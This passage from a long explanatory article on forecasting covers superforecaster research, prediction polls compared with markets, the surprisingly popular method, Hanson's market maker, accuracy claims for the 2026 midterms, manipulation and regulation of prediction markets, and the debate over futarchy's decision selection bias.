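In the tournament's first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 poll forecasters to different kinds of training and working arrangements. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

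Mellers and colleagues found that training helped, seeing others' forecasts helped more, and working in a team helped most. At the end of the year they named 60 top performers, about the best 2%, "superforecasters" and put them in five teams of 12. The average scores below are from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
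|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The first year's winners did not slip back towards the average, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports the same for a second year running. But the experiment doesn't show how much of their lead was talent, because it had no comparison group of equally good forecasters left in ordinary teams. Superforecasters also had a flattering title, were grouped with each other, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in regular teams.

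These are averages of individual scores, and better individuals may not make a better crowd if they all come to think alike. The fourth season tested the crowds on 136 questions. A simple average of 430 ordinary team forecasters scored 0.228, which the full algorithm improved to 0.203. A simple average of 139 superforecasters scored 0.166, which the algorithm improved to 0.156. Selecting superforecasters therefore improved the score more than applying the algorithm did. Even two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, averaged 0.176, better than the algorithm achieved with the 430 ordinary forecasters.

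The project won the tournament, though the published margins come from interested parties. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* cites a claim by Good Judgment, the project's commercial successor, that the superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any rival research team's. It argues that the project would still have won even if exploiting the scoring flaw had been worth 10% to 20%. *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, from the university's own news service, Penn Today, puts the superforecasters' lead over the intelligence community at about 30%.

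### Polls against markets

The main alternative to a poll is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and others from the project compared the two by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to forecast the same 261 events in either a market or a poll.

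The market beat the simple mean of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10% to 20%. The project's markets used play money, and he acknowledged that nobody had tested polls against a real-money market with thousands of traders.

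That result has since weakened. In 2017 the market's traders could deal only with each other, which works badly when few people are trading. The later comparison by Atanasov and colleagues used markets with an automated trader that always offered a price. Polls still scored slightly better, at 0.203 against 0.215 for ordinary forecasters and 0.156 against 0.173 for elite ones, but the difference could have been chance. Part of the difference came from extremising, which the polls used and the markets didn't. Applying the elite polls' power of 1.32 to the elite market's prices improved their score to 0.161. For an organisation choosing between polls and markets, finding good forecasters matters more than the choice of system. Polls have some advantage in finding them, because their rankings of ordinary forecasters were more stable from season to season.

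### Asking what other people will say

Forecasters can't be weighted by track record when they have none. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method that needs only one question. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than they predicted.

Most people who were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania wrongly said yes, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered, because they could see why others would make the mistake. "Yes" won the vote but got fewer votes than people had predicted, so "no" was the "surprisingly popular" answer. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped, because both sides were about equally sure.

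Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People who know these figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a share between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, it is lower than predicted, which shows that Philadelphia isn't the capital, even though a majority would say yes in either case.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, which gave the method little information. Its lead over picking the answer with the most confident supporters was not statistically significant.

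The art results show most clearly how the method corrects for a vote counting shared knowledge once per voter. In this case, the shared knowledge is that expensive paintings are rare. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%. The method can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has, and people with a stake in the result could lie about what they expect others to say.

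### Slow questions and unused answers

Scoring requires questions with indisputable answers. The question about Berlusconi had to cover resignation, a lost election or confidence vote, and any other way of leaving office. Scoring also requires answers that arrive soon. The tournament's median question lasted 82 days, and Atanasov wrote that the project needed about twenty questions to tell who was skilled. A panel that forecast only events ten years away would wait a decade for its first scores. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of predictions about AGI. The surprisingly popular method can produce an answer to a question that will never resolve, but nobody can check that answer.

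Accurate forecasts may still go unused. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers have historically underused them, partly because a 20% chance of some event says little about whether a given action would change it. The forecaster Robert de Neufville makes a similar complaint in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). People who have to decide need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so, and convening human forecasters to examine every option is often too slow and expensive. (He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, which he expects to make this cheaper.)

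Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions instead. A council like Pickering's could ask for the chance of a flood within five years if it builds the bunds, and the chance if it doesn't. The two forecasts would be far more useful than a single number, but only the one for the option the council chose could be scored.

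## How do prediction markets work, and how accurate are they?

In a prediction market, forecasters set their own weight by how much money they risk, whereas in a prediction poll the organiser sets it. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain 10 cents on each contract bought at 60 cents. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely would rather buy the opposite contract, which costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Buying on either side moves the price until few people expect to profit from moving it further, which is why people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

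When the polls closed in Florida's election for governor in November 2026, a contract on Byron Donalds cost 66 cents, according to *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election*, a report by the local public broadcaster WGCU. Donalds won, so anyone who bought at that price made 34 cents a contract.

Several contracts together can show how likely each of a range of outcomes is. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US derivatives regulator. In July 2025, a contract that paid if the top of the Federal Reserve's target range for interest rates ended the year above 4% cost 40 cents, and one for above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The 18-cent difference implied an 18% chance that the top of the range would end the year at exactly 4.25%.

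### When the price is not a probability

Fees leave some wrong prices uncorrected. If each trade costs 2 cents, nobody who puts the chance between 58% and 62% can expect to profit at a price of 60 cents. Tying up money has a cost too. Suppose a contract on an impossible event trades at 3 cents and settles in a year. To correct the price, a trader has to pay 97 cents for the opposite contract and wait a year to gain 3 cents, which is less than a savings account at 4% would pay. (The problem shrinks if the exchange pays interest on the money.)

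Traders' attitudes to risk also affect prices. A builder who would lose work in a recession might pay 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a recession happens, while believing the chance is only 20%, because the dollar would arrive when it was most useful. Economists call the extra 5 cents a risk premium.

The economist Charles Manski raised a more basic objection in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004). If traders care only about expected profit and stake everything they have, a price reveals only a range for their average belief. His example was a contract that paid if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003, which cost 75 cents in October 2002. With $100 each, a buyer could afford about 133 contracts at 75 cents, while someone betting the other way could afford 400 at 25 cents. Each contract needs a matching one on the other side, so there must be three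 buyers for every seller. This means 75% of traders put the chance above 75%, but their average belief could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people bet everything they own on a small difference of opinion. In their basic model, traders bet more as the gap between belief and price grows:

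contracts bought = wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price))

A negative number means the trader sells. Purchases must equal sales, which happens only when the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other common assumptions about risk, the price was usually within about a percentage point of the average belief, as long as traders didn't disagree too widely. The gap was largest for very likely and very unlikely events.

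Manski's result is correct for the traders he described, but real traders are probably closer to those in the reply. According to *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a price can predict events well without matching traders' average belief, so its accuracy has to be judged from evidence. Manski preferred to ask people directly for their probabilities and suggested rewarding accuracy with a proper scoring rule. The Good Judgment Project's polls later worked in much the same way.

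### A market maker with a fixed budget

If five engineers at a company are forecasting a launch date, two of them may never want to trade at the same moment, which leaves each without anyone to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson's solution was a program that always offers a price and takes the other side of every trade. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) shows that such a program works both in a busy market and with only one trader. He recommended the logarithmic version, which he developed further in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007).

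The program keeps track of how many shares it has sold on each outcome, where a share pays $1 if that outcome happens. For a yes-or-no question, write q₁ for the "yes" shares sold and q₂ for the "no" shares. The cost function is

C = b · ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of one more "yes" share, or strictly of a tiny fraction of one, is

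price of yes = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

The sponsor chooses b, which controls how fast the price moves. Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. Both prices are 50 cents, and C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.315. If someone buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.408. The buyer pays the difference, $28.09, and the price of "yes" rises to about 62 cents. If the event happens, the sponsor pays out $50, for a net loss of $21.91. Otherwise the sponsor keeps the $28.09.

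The sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, about $69, however many shares traders buy. If traders buy 1,000 "yes" shares in all, for example, they pay $930.69 and receive $1,000 when the event happens, so the sponsor loses $69.31. With n outcomes that start at equal prices, the maximum loss is b × ln n. A larger b makes prices harder to move but the market more expensive to sponsor. With b at 1,000, buying the same 50 shares would move the price only to 51%, and the sponsor could lose up to $693, while with b at 10, it would move the price to 99%, and the sponsor could lose up to $7.

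The design turns a scoring rule into a market. A trader who moves the price from p to p′ gains b × ln(p′/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. This gain is the improvement in the logarithmic score, which is proper, like the Brier score. Someone who trades once, has enough money and cares only about expected profit therefore does best by moving the price to the probability they believe is right. Each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the sponsor pays only for the total improvement from the opening price to the last one, however many people trade.

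On Kalshi, by contrast, every contract needs a buyer and a seller, and professional firms such as Susquehanna keep offers open, hoping to profit from them.

### From Iowa to the Federal Reserve

The Iowa Electronic Markets, which opened in 1988, made prediction markets well known. Traders could buy contracts that paid $1 if a presidential candidate won the popular vote, and others that paid in proportion to the candidate's share of the vote. Manski recounts that in 2003, after a public outcry, the Pentagon's research agency cancelled a market it had been developing on events such as terrorist attacks, and cited the success of election markets to explain why it had pursued the project.

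Election markets have not consistently beaten polls or statistical models. In Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling*, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien describes his 2012 comparison, which concluded that markets had predicted no better than polls since scientific polling began in the 1930s. *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) tested election models with a hypothetical trader who bet on their forecasts. No model beat the market on the headline contract, but some clearly beat it on less visible races.

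Economic data allow a cleaner test, because new figures come out every month and professionals publish forecasts of them. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's prices since 2022 with the news company Bloomberg's "consensus", a median-type summary of economists' forecasts, and, for interest rates, with an established futures market. The table gives average errors in percentage points on the day of each announcement.

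| What was forecast | Benchmark | Mean of Kalshi's distribution | Median of Kalshi's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's forecasts were roughly as accurate as the professionals'. Its advantage on consumer price inflation was only weakly significant for the median, and its perfect record on interest rates depended on a single meeting in September 2024, when traders correctly favoured a half-point cut over a quarter-point one. Low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than prices implied, as we would expect if some traders were buying insurance against bad news.

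The stronger case for these markets is that they update continuously and cover events that no other market does. Before the Fed's July 2025 meeting, the implied chance of a rate cut rose to 25% after two governors spoke, then fell after a strong jobs report. A survey published every six weeks would have missed both moves.

### The 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first since prediction markets became mainstream. The next day, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote on X that market favourites had won 479 of the first 487 races, or 98% (post reproduced in Boniello, 2026, *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*). Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, claimed 98.4% accuracy for its prices on the day before the vote.

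The companies chose what to count. The Hill's report, which reached readers elsewhere through UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts*, explains that Kalshi had taken its prices at 5 p.m. on election day and left out races without a declared winner. Ross Dalke of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that the early results may be the easier ones to forecast, and that many races were predictable anyway. WGCU's later tally shows how much the choice of moment matters:

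| When Kalshi's favourite was recorded | House | Senate | Governors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | 384 of 409 | 30 of 34 | 31 of 34 |
| One month before | 389 of 409 | 31 of 34 | 31 of 34 |
| One day before | 395 of 409 | 32 of 34 | 33 of 34 |
| When polls closed | 400 of 409 | 33 of 34 | 33 of 34 |

Independent assessments were less favourable. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group critical of election betting, combined prices from Kalshi and Polymarket's two platforms. It found that the combined prices correctly predicted the winner in 91% of Senate races and 95% of House races, about the same as an equally weighted average of six election models, according to The Straits Times' *Most winnings on Polymarket midterm bets went to top 1% of bettors*. A New York Times review, summarised by WGCU, concluded that markets did better near election day but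 were no more accurate than polls for most of the season.

### Why "98% correct" means little

Counting how often the favourite wins does not distinguish a price of 51 cents from one of 99 cents. If favourites win 95 of 100 races, a forecaster who gave every favourite a 51% chance and one who gave every favourite 95% have both picked 95% of the winners. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be about 0.24 and 0.05. The first forecaster did scarcely better than someone who said 50% every time, who would score 0.25.

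Safe seats also inflate the count, since anyone who follows politics can name the winner in most districts. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, an online research tracker, showed that Kalshi and Polymarket had picked 85.9% of winners one day ahead in a broader set of elections, with a Brier score of 0.08.

The critics' comparison has the same weakness as the companies' claims, because markets and models can pick the same winners even if one gives much better probabilities. In its own post-election analysis, Kalshi used the Brier score, which is the right kind of measure, and reported that it had beaten most models by a wide margin. But Kalshi also picked the races and the cut-off time, and it had an interest in the result.

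The individual forecasts don't settle the matter either. Thomas, in *Prediction Markets Scored 'Huge Win' on Election Night, Says Bloomberg's Joe Weisenthal*, writes that Kalshi gave the Democrats a 94% chance of winning the House, against 96% in the forecaster Nate Silver's model and 98% in G. Elliott Morris's. They won it, so the models did slightly better on that question. On the size of the victory, Kalshi had put the chance of more than 250 Democratic seats at 28%, while Morris's model gave 10% to at least 255, and the party was heading for about 255. (Neither side is neutral. The article comes from Benzinga, which has a data agreement with Kalshi, and Silver has advised Polymarket.)

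A national swing moves many races together, so hundreds of races amount to far fewer independent tests. Markets and models also influence each other. Silver complained that traders had taken their direction from polls and models, and other forecasters told LoGiurato much the same in *Kalshi's Curious Credit Grab* (2026). WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026) notes that the election company Decision Desk HQ, in turn, includes market prices in its model. Markets might do considerably worse without polls, and we can't work out from the midterms how much worse.

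### Who supplies the information?

Mansour explained the result by saying that markets gather knowledge scattered among millions of ordinary people. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's figures on Polymarket's overseas platform suggest that a much smaller group supplies it. The top 1% of accounts, 819 in all, took 91% of roughly $23 million in winnings on congressional races, and 82 of them took more than half. The other 99% together lost $15 million. Many of the big winners traded around the clock or across very many races, which the researchers took as signs of automation or professional trading.

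This is evidence against Mansour's version of the "wisdom of crowds", in which millions of people each contribute a piece. Economists have long had another explanation for accurate prices that doesn't require such a crowd. David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, told Undark that a few well-informed traders can in theory move the price to where it should be, however many uninformed ones there are. If this explanation is right, a few traders should make large profits. The Good Judgment Project's algorithm also relied heavily on a minority, but it weighted people by past accuracy, whereas a market weights them by money.

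The traders with the most money may become the most accurate over time, if good forecasters grow rich and bad ones drop out, but this doesn't always happen. Rothschild and the economist Rajiv Sethi studied nearly 300,000 trades on the Irish exchange Intrade during the 2012 presidential election and found that prices leaned towards the views of the best-funded traders, who were not necessarily the best informed.

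Concentrated winnings don't prove skill. If one person bets $10,000 on a coin toss against 99 people who bet about $100 each, 1% of the players have an even chance of taking all the winnings. Stakes on Polymarket were also very unequal. The Collective's own *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported in August that 1% of accounts were behind 68% of the betting there. And in a year when one party did better than expected almost everywhere, anyone who had bet heavily on that party would look skilled. A better test would be whether the same accounts win again in the next election.

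On a commercial exchange, the losing traders pay for the information the market produces, whereas a sponsor using Hanson's market maker pays for it out of a fixed budget. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* also reports that New York City residents lost $17.6 million on Kalshi between January and early August, while "institutional" traders there won $210 million. Kalshi replied that many of these institutions are individuals with a registered company, and that skilled traders make the market more efficient. That may well be true, but the public gets free forecasts at the expense of people whom the companies encourage to believe they can win.

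### Manipulation and thin markets

In October 2024 Polymarket put Donald Trump's chance of winning the presidency at 66%, although national polls were almost tied. A single French trader using four accounts had bet heavily on him. Before the vote, *How a French gambler's huge bet spiked Trump's odds on Polymarket* (Cuthbertson, 2024) described the trades as proof of how easily one rich person could manipulate the market. Polymarket said it had no evidence that the trader meant to do so.

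According to CBS News' *How a French "whale" made over $80 million on Polymarket*, the trader had paid for private polls in three swing states that asked people how they expected others in their social circle to vote. These polls showed much more support for Trump than the usual question did. He won over $80 million, and Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said that nobody would go to such trouble for $80,000. The case shows how a market can pay for new information, though one correct bet doesn't show that his polling method was sound. People watching the price beforehand couldn't have known whether the buyer had evidence or a political motive.

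In 2012 one trader on Intrade placed a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million. Defenders of prediction markets say such losses protect against manipulation, because other traders can profit by betting against a price that is too high. Diercks and colleagues cite work by Hanson and Ryan Oprea showing that markets can forecast reliably even when someone tries to manipulate them. Kalshi and Polymarket likewise say that prices soon recover from large bets.

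This defence works only if someone with money ready is watching the market. In August 2026 the Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 7,466 markets on congressional races and found that 87% held less than $10,000 (*Gambling on Democracy*, 2026). Most of the money went to a few famous Senate races. KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* (2026) reports that by the end of September, 58% of the contracts were on winning margins and only 16% on winners, and that many of the more obscure contracts hardly traded. A news organisation that quotes a price from a thinly traded market may be quoting one person's opinion, so it would help if it also reported how much money is behind the price.

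### Insider trading

People who already know whether a military strike will happen can bet on it in a prediction market. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), an Anti-Corruption Data Collective study of every settled market on Polymarket, found that long shots in military markets won 52% of the time. Bets that other traders consider unlikely should mostly lose. The pattern suggests that some traders had inside information, but it doesn't show which ones, and the other traders may just have been bad at judging such events.

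Inside information moves the price closer to the truth, but trading on it causes other harms. Ordinary traders lose money to insiders they can't compete with, and officials gain a reason to leak secrets or even change a decision. Candidates pose a similar problem because they can affect their own results. Kalshi has suspended several for betting on their own races, and the broadcaster NPR found campaign staff doing the same. The companies say they monitor trading and refer suspicious cases to the authorities, and Kalshi bars politicians and campaign workers from election bets.

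Some election officials worry less about market prices than about trust, fearing that voters will suspect anyone with money at stake of trying to influence the outcome. Maryland's elections administrator, Jared DeMarinis, calls the spread of election betting a "troubling trend" (Fortune, 2026).

### Are long shots overpriced?

Racetrack bettors have long paid too much for outsiders, and Wlezien documented the same bias in US election markets in 2008. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show how it can arise even when traders' average belief is correct. If traders aren't very averse to risk, prices drift towards 50 cents, which makes outsiders look more likely to win than they are. The cost of tying up money to bet against a 3-cent contract has the same effect.

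In the 2026 primaries, the error seems to have gone the other way. HR NEWS (2026) describes a study in which the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, examined Kalshi's odds on the day before 645 contests. In the races the group classed as competitive, underdogs won about 30% more often than their prices implied, so a candidate priced at 20% would have won about 26% of the time. One underdog, Angie Nixon, was priced at about 5 cents and won Florida's Democratic Senate primary by more than ten points. This is a single study by a campaigning organisation, and its result depends on which races count as competitive.

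When a 95% favourite lost a Wisconsin primary that August, one of Kalshi's founders wrote that "5% is not 0%," Fortune reported. This is a fair answer, since even a well-calibrated market has to be wrong about some of its 95% favourites. But it could be given after every miss, so only a long record can show whether a market is well calibrated. The record is fairly good overall. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026) says that academic studies, including one of nearly 2,500 markets on the 2024 elections, have generally found prices well calibrated. Good calibration across thousands of contracts can still hide errors in a particular kind of race.

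### The law in the United States

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the United States, used to oppose commercial election betting. HR NEWS recounts that the commission fined Polymarket $1.4 million in 2022 for running an unregistered exchange and barred it from the country. In 2023 the commission refused to let Kalshi offer contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued and won in September 2024, and the commission dropped its appeal in May 2025 under the Trump administration. Polymarket returned to the country by buying a licensed exchange.

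In June 2026 the commission proposed a rule under which it would review contracts one at a time. It could ban a contract for involving "gaming", which the rule defined to include sports but not elections. Sixteen organisations objected that this definition would allow gambling on elections. Shortly before the midterms, the rule was still not final, and none of the at least 21 bills on prediction markets introduced in Congress by July had passed either chamber. In late November the commission was still in court trying to stop state governments from regulating the exchanges.

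## Can a market choose a policy?

The markets described so far only forecast events. Robin Hanson, who designed the automated market maker, wanted to use market prices to make decisions too. He first posted the idea in April 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026), and he calls the version for governments futarchy. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007) proposes that elected representatives oversee how the country measures its welfare, while speculators bet on which policies will raise it.

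### One decision, two markets

Suppose a town council is considering a new concert hall, and voters have chosen average household income five years from now as their measure of success. The council opens two conditional markets for a contract that pays £1 for every £1,000 of average income. Trades in one market count only if the council builds the hall, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't.

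Someone who buys at £34 in the "build" market receives £36 if the council builds the hall and average income turns out to be £36,000. If the council doesn't build it, the exchange cancels the trade and returns the £34. When trading closes, the council chooses the option with the higher price. If "build" stands at £34 and "don't build" at £35, it drops the hall. The exchange then cancels all "build" trades, and the "don't build" contracts pay out when the income figures appear five years later. The Ethereum Foundation (2014), which supports a large cryptocurrency network, outlined the same procedure on its blog.

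### What accompanies a policy and what it causes

Now suppose the hall would lower average income by £1,000 whatever else happened. A manufacturer may also open a factory nearby, which would raise average income by £10,000. Traders put the chance of that at 50%. The councillors will learn whether the factory is coming before they decide, and everyone expects them to build the hall only if the factory comes.

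| | Factory comes | No factory | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall built | £39,000 | £29,000 | £34,000 |
| No hall | £40,000 | £30,000 | £35,000 |

The town is better off without the hall in both columns. But the "build" contract counts only if the factory comes, so traders will pay £39 for it. The "don't build" contract counts only if the factory doesn't come, so it is worth £30. The prices make it look as if the hall would raise incomes by £9,000. They would still be misleading if the link between the factory and the hall were imperfect. If the council built the hall in 80% of good times and 10% of bad ones, the prices would be about £37.90 for "build" and £31.80 for "don't build".

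The traders' prices are correct conditional estimates, which give the income to expect if we learn that the council has built the hall. The council needs a causal estimate, the income to expect if it builds the hall and nothing else changes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight compares conditional prices to health statistics. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little.

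A decision can also reveal something about the person who makes it. In one of Dynomight's examples, Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but there are rumours that the chair of the board has come to hate him. If she fires him, the rumours are probably true, and she may damage the company to hurt him further. Traders would therefore expect a lower share price if she fires him, even though firing him would by itself raise it.

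### The argument of 2025

Hanson had already listed this problem as "decision selection bias" in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 forum post, argued that it could cause futarchy to lead a society to the wrong decision. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that the problem remains even if the decision-maker promises to obey the prices.

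The argument uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has its own market, and when trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other people discover that coin B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

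Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the exchange cancels bets when the price ends up too low. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases expect the same payout from any contract, so they will bid the same amount even though they disagree about how good the option is.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, actually ran the coin market and announced that he would reveal what kind of coin B was a day before the close. Traders pushed coin B to about 90%, but the reveal corrected the price before the market closed, so the final choice was sound. Dynomight then proposed a version in which the market might close before anyone learned the truth. Each day there would be a 1 in 30 chance that the market closed immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser revealed what kind of coin B was.

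Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that prices in both versions would be badly biased. In the second version, the market is as likely to close before the revelation as after it, so until the revelation coin B should trade at about 74 cents (0.59 / 0.795), above coin A's 60 cents. An early close would therefore mean flipping the worse coin. Here that lowers the chance of heads by one percentage point, but a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads would also trade above coin A, at about 62 cents.

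Hanson counters that the bias arises only when new information appears after traders set the price and before someone decides. If the closing date is uncertain, he suggests holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. Nobody would then expect information to arrive between the price and the decision.

A reader who replied to Dynomight defended futarchy differently, arguing that traders can afford to overpay for an option only while they expect a refund, so the bias should shrink as the option gets closer to winning. This defence is weaker when the market might close early, because coin B can be well ahead and still overpriced. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, in the site's newsletter, accepted that the coin market was flawed but likened the flaw to gerrymandering, which democracies try to limit without giving up elections.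 It also argued that the set-up was artificial, since real traders rarely know the exact odds or when a secret will come out.

Dynomight is right that a council can't take conditional prices at face value, but as Hanson argues, a council that controls its own timetable can largely avoid this bias. Dynomight still favours more conditional markets, as long as people treat the prices as sceptically as they would any other correlation.

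### What the remedies cost

In the concert hall example, the council could announce that it will decide on Friday, before the factory news, and follow Friday's prices. The decision then wouldn't depend on the factory news, and the prices would settle at £34 and £35. But the council couldn't wait for information that might change the best choice, and governments have trouble keeping to such a timetable when a war or a banking crisis breaks out.

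In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recommends that decision-makers publish what they know or let people with access to their information trade in the market. Publishing would be awkward for a council negotiating with the manufacturer. Letting insiders trade may drive away outsiders who expect to lose to them. It also gives a councillor who holds contracts a reason to vote for whichever option makes those contracts pay out.

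Random decisions deal with the bias more directly. The council could roll two dice and, if both showed a one, let a coin toss decide whether to build the hall. Contracts that counted only in that case would trade at £34 and £35, because the coin toss has no connection with the factory. But the council would build a bad hall once in 72 times, and the exchange would cancel the contracts 35 times out of 36, which gives traders little reason to research the question.

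*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows how to restore that incentive. The paper is mainly concerned with traders who lie. Suppose a manager will hire whichever of two developers looks more likely to finish a project on time, and the markets give A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with B's figure but believes A's should be 70%. If she corrects A's price, the manager still hires B, and she earns nothing because the exchange cancels the market on A. If she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and she collects her reward. Her false bet on B costs her nothing, because the exchange cancels that market instead.

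Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts unless every option has some chance of being chosen. They solve this by dividing each payout by the probability of the choice that was made. If the manager hires the apparently weaker developer 5% of the time, the exchange multiplies the payouts in that case by 20. On average, correcting A's price then pays as much as it would in an ordinary prediction market, and lying about B loses money.

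The sponsor needs a bigger budget for this. The market maker in the previous section could lose at most about $69. Here it could lose about $1,390 if the manager hired the less likely developer, and about $69,000 if the chance of that were one in a thousand. The proof also assumes that experts care only about their expected winnings from the market, which isn't true of a builder who wants the contract for the concert hall.

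Hanson has a less harmful suggestion, which is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. Skipping a good change now and then is usually better than making a bad one. But a reader pointed out that the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection. In the concert hall example, if the council randomly rejected 5% of the halls it would have built, the ordinary "don't build" price would rise only from £30 to about £30.50, because most rejections would still happen when there was no factory. A contract that counted only after a random rejection would trade at £40, which is £1 above the "build" price and would show that building the hall does harm.

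Randomising makes most sense for an organisation with many small, reversible decisions, such as a charity choosing among similar projects. A government should not decide at random whether to impose a no-fly zone.

### Who chooses the measure?

Even perfect causal estimates would only show the council how to raise average income. One way to raise it is to make the town so expensive that poorer households leave. Voters who picked the measure probably didn't want that, but traders have no reason to price the policy lower because of it. Small details of wording matter too. The Manifold newsletter gives a hypothetical example of a market on war with Venezuela that counts an attack on any ship that has left the country as war.

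Hanson wants several independent agencies to measure national welfare, with enough monitoring to deter corruption, and he wants courts to be able to strike down some changes to how welfare is defined. He would also let the measure count actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so it could in principle include a right to be consulted, but someone would still have to decide how much income that right is worth. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. The residents of Pickering who objected to the look of the flood defences would have found it hard to put their objection into an index beforehand. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may choose the measure and frame the question, even if a routine vote approves their choices.

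Tying up money also costs more when the measure takes years to observe. At 4% interest, £35 grows to about £42.60 in five years, so few traders would buy a contract for £35 just because they expected it to pay £40. Pricing errors of that size could easily hide the hall's £1 effect, although an error that affected both markets equally would cancel out when the council compared them.

### From companies to MetaDAO

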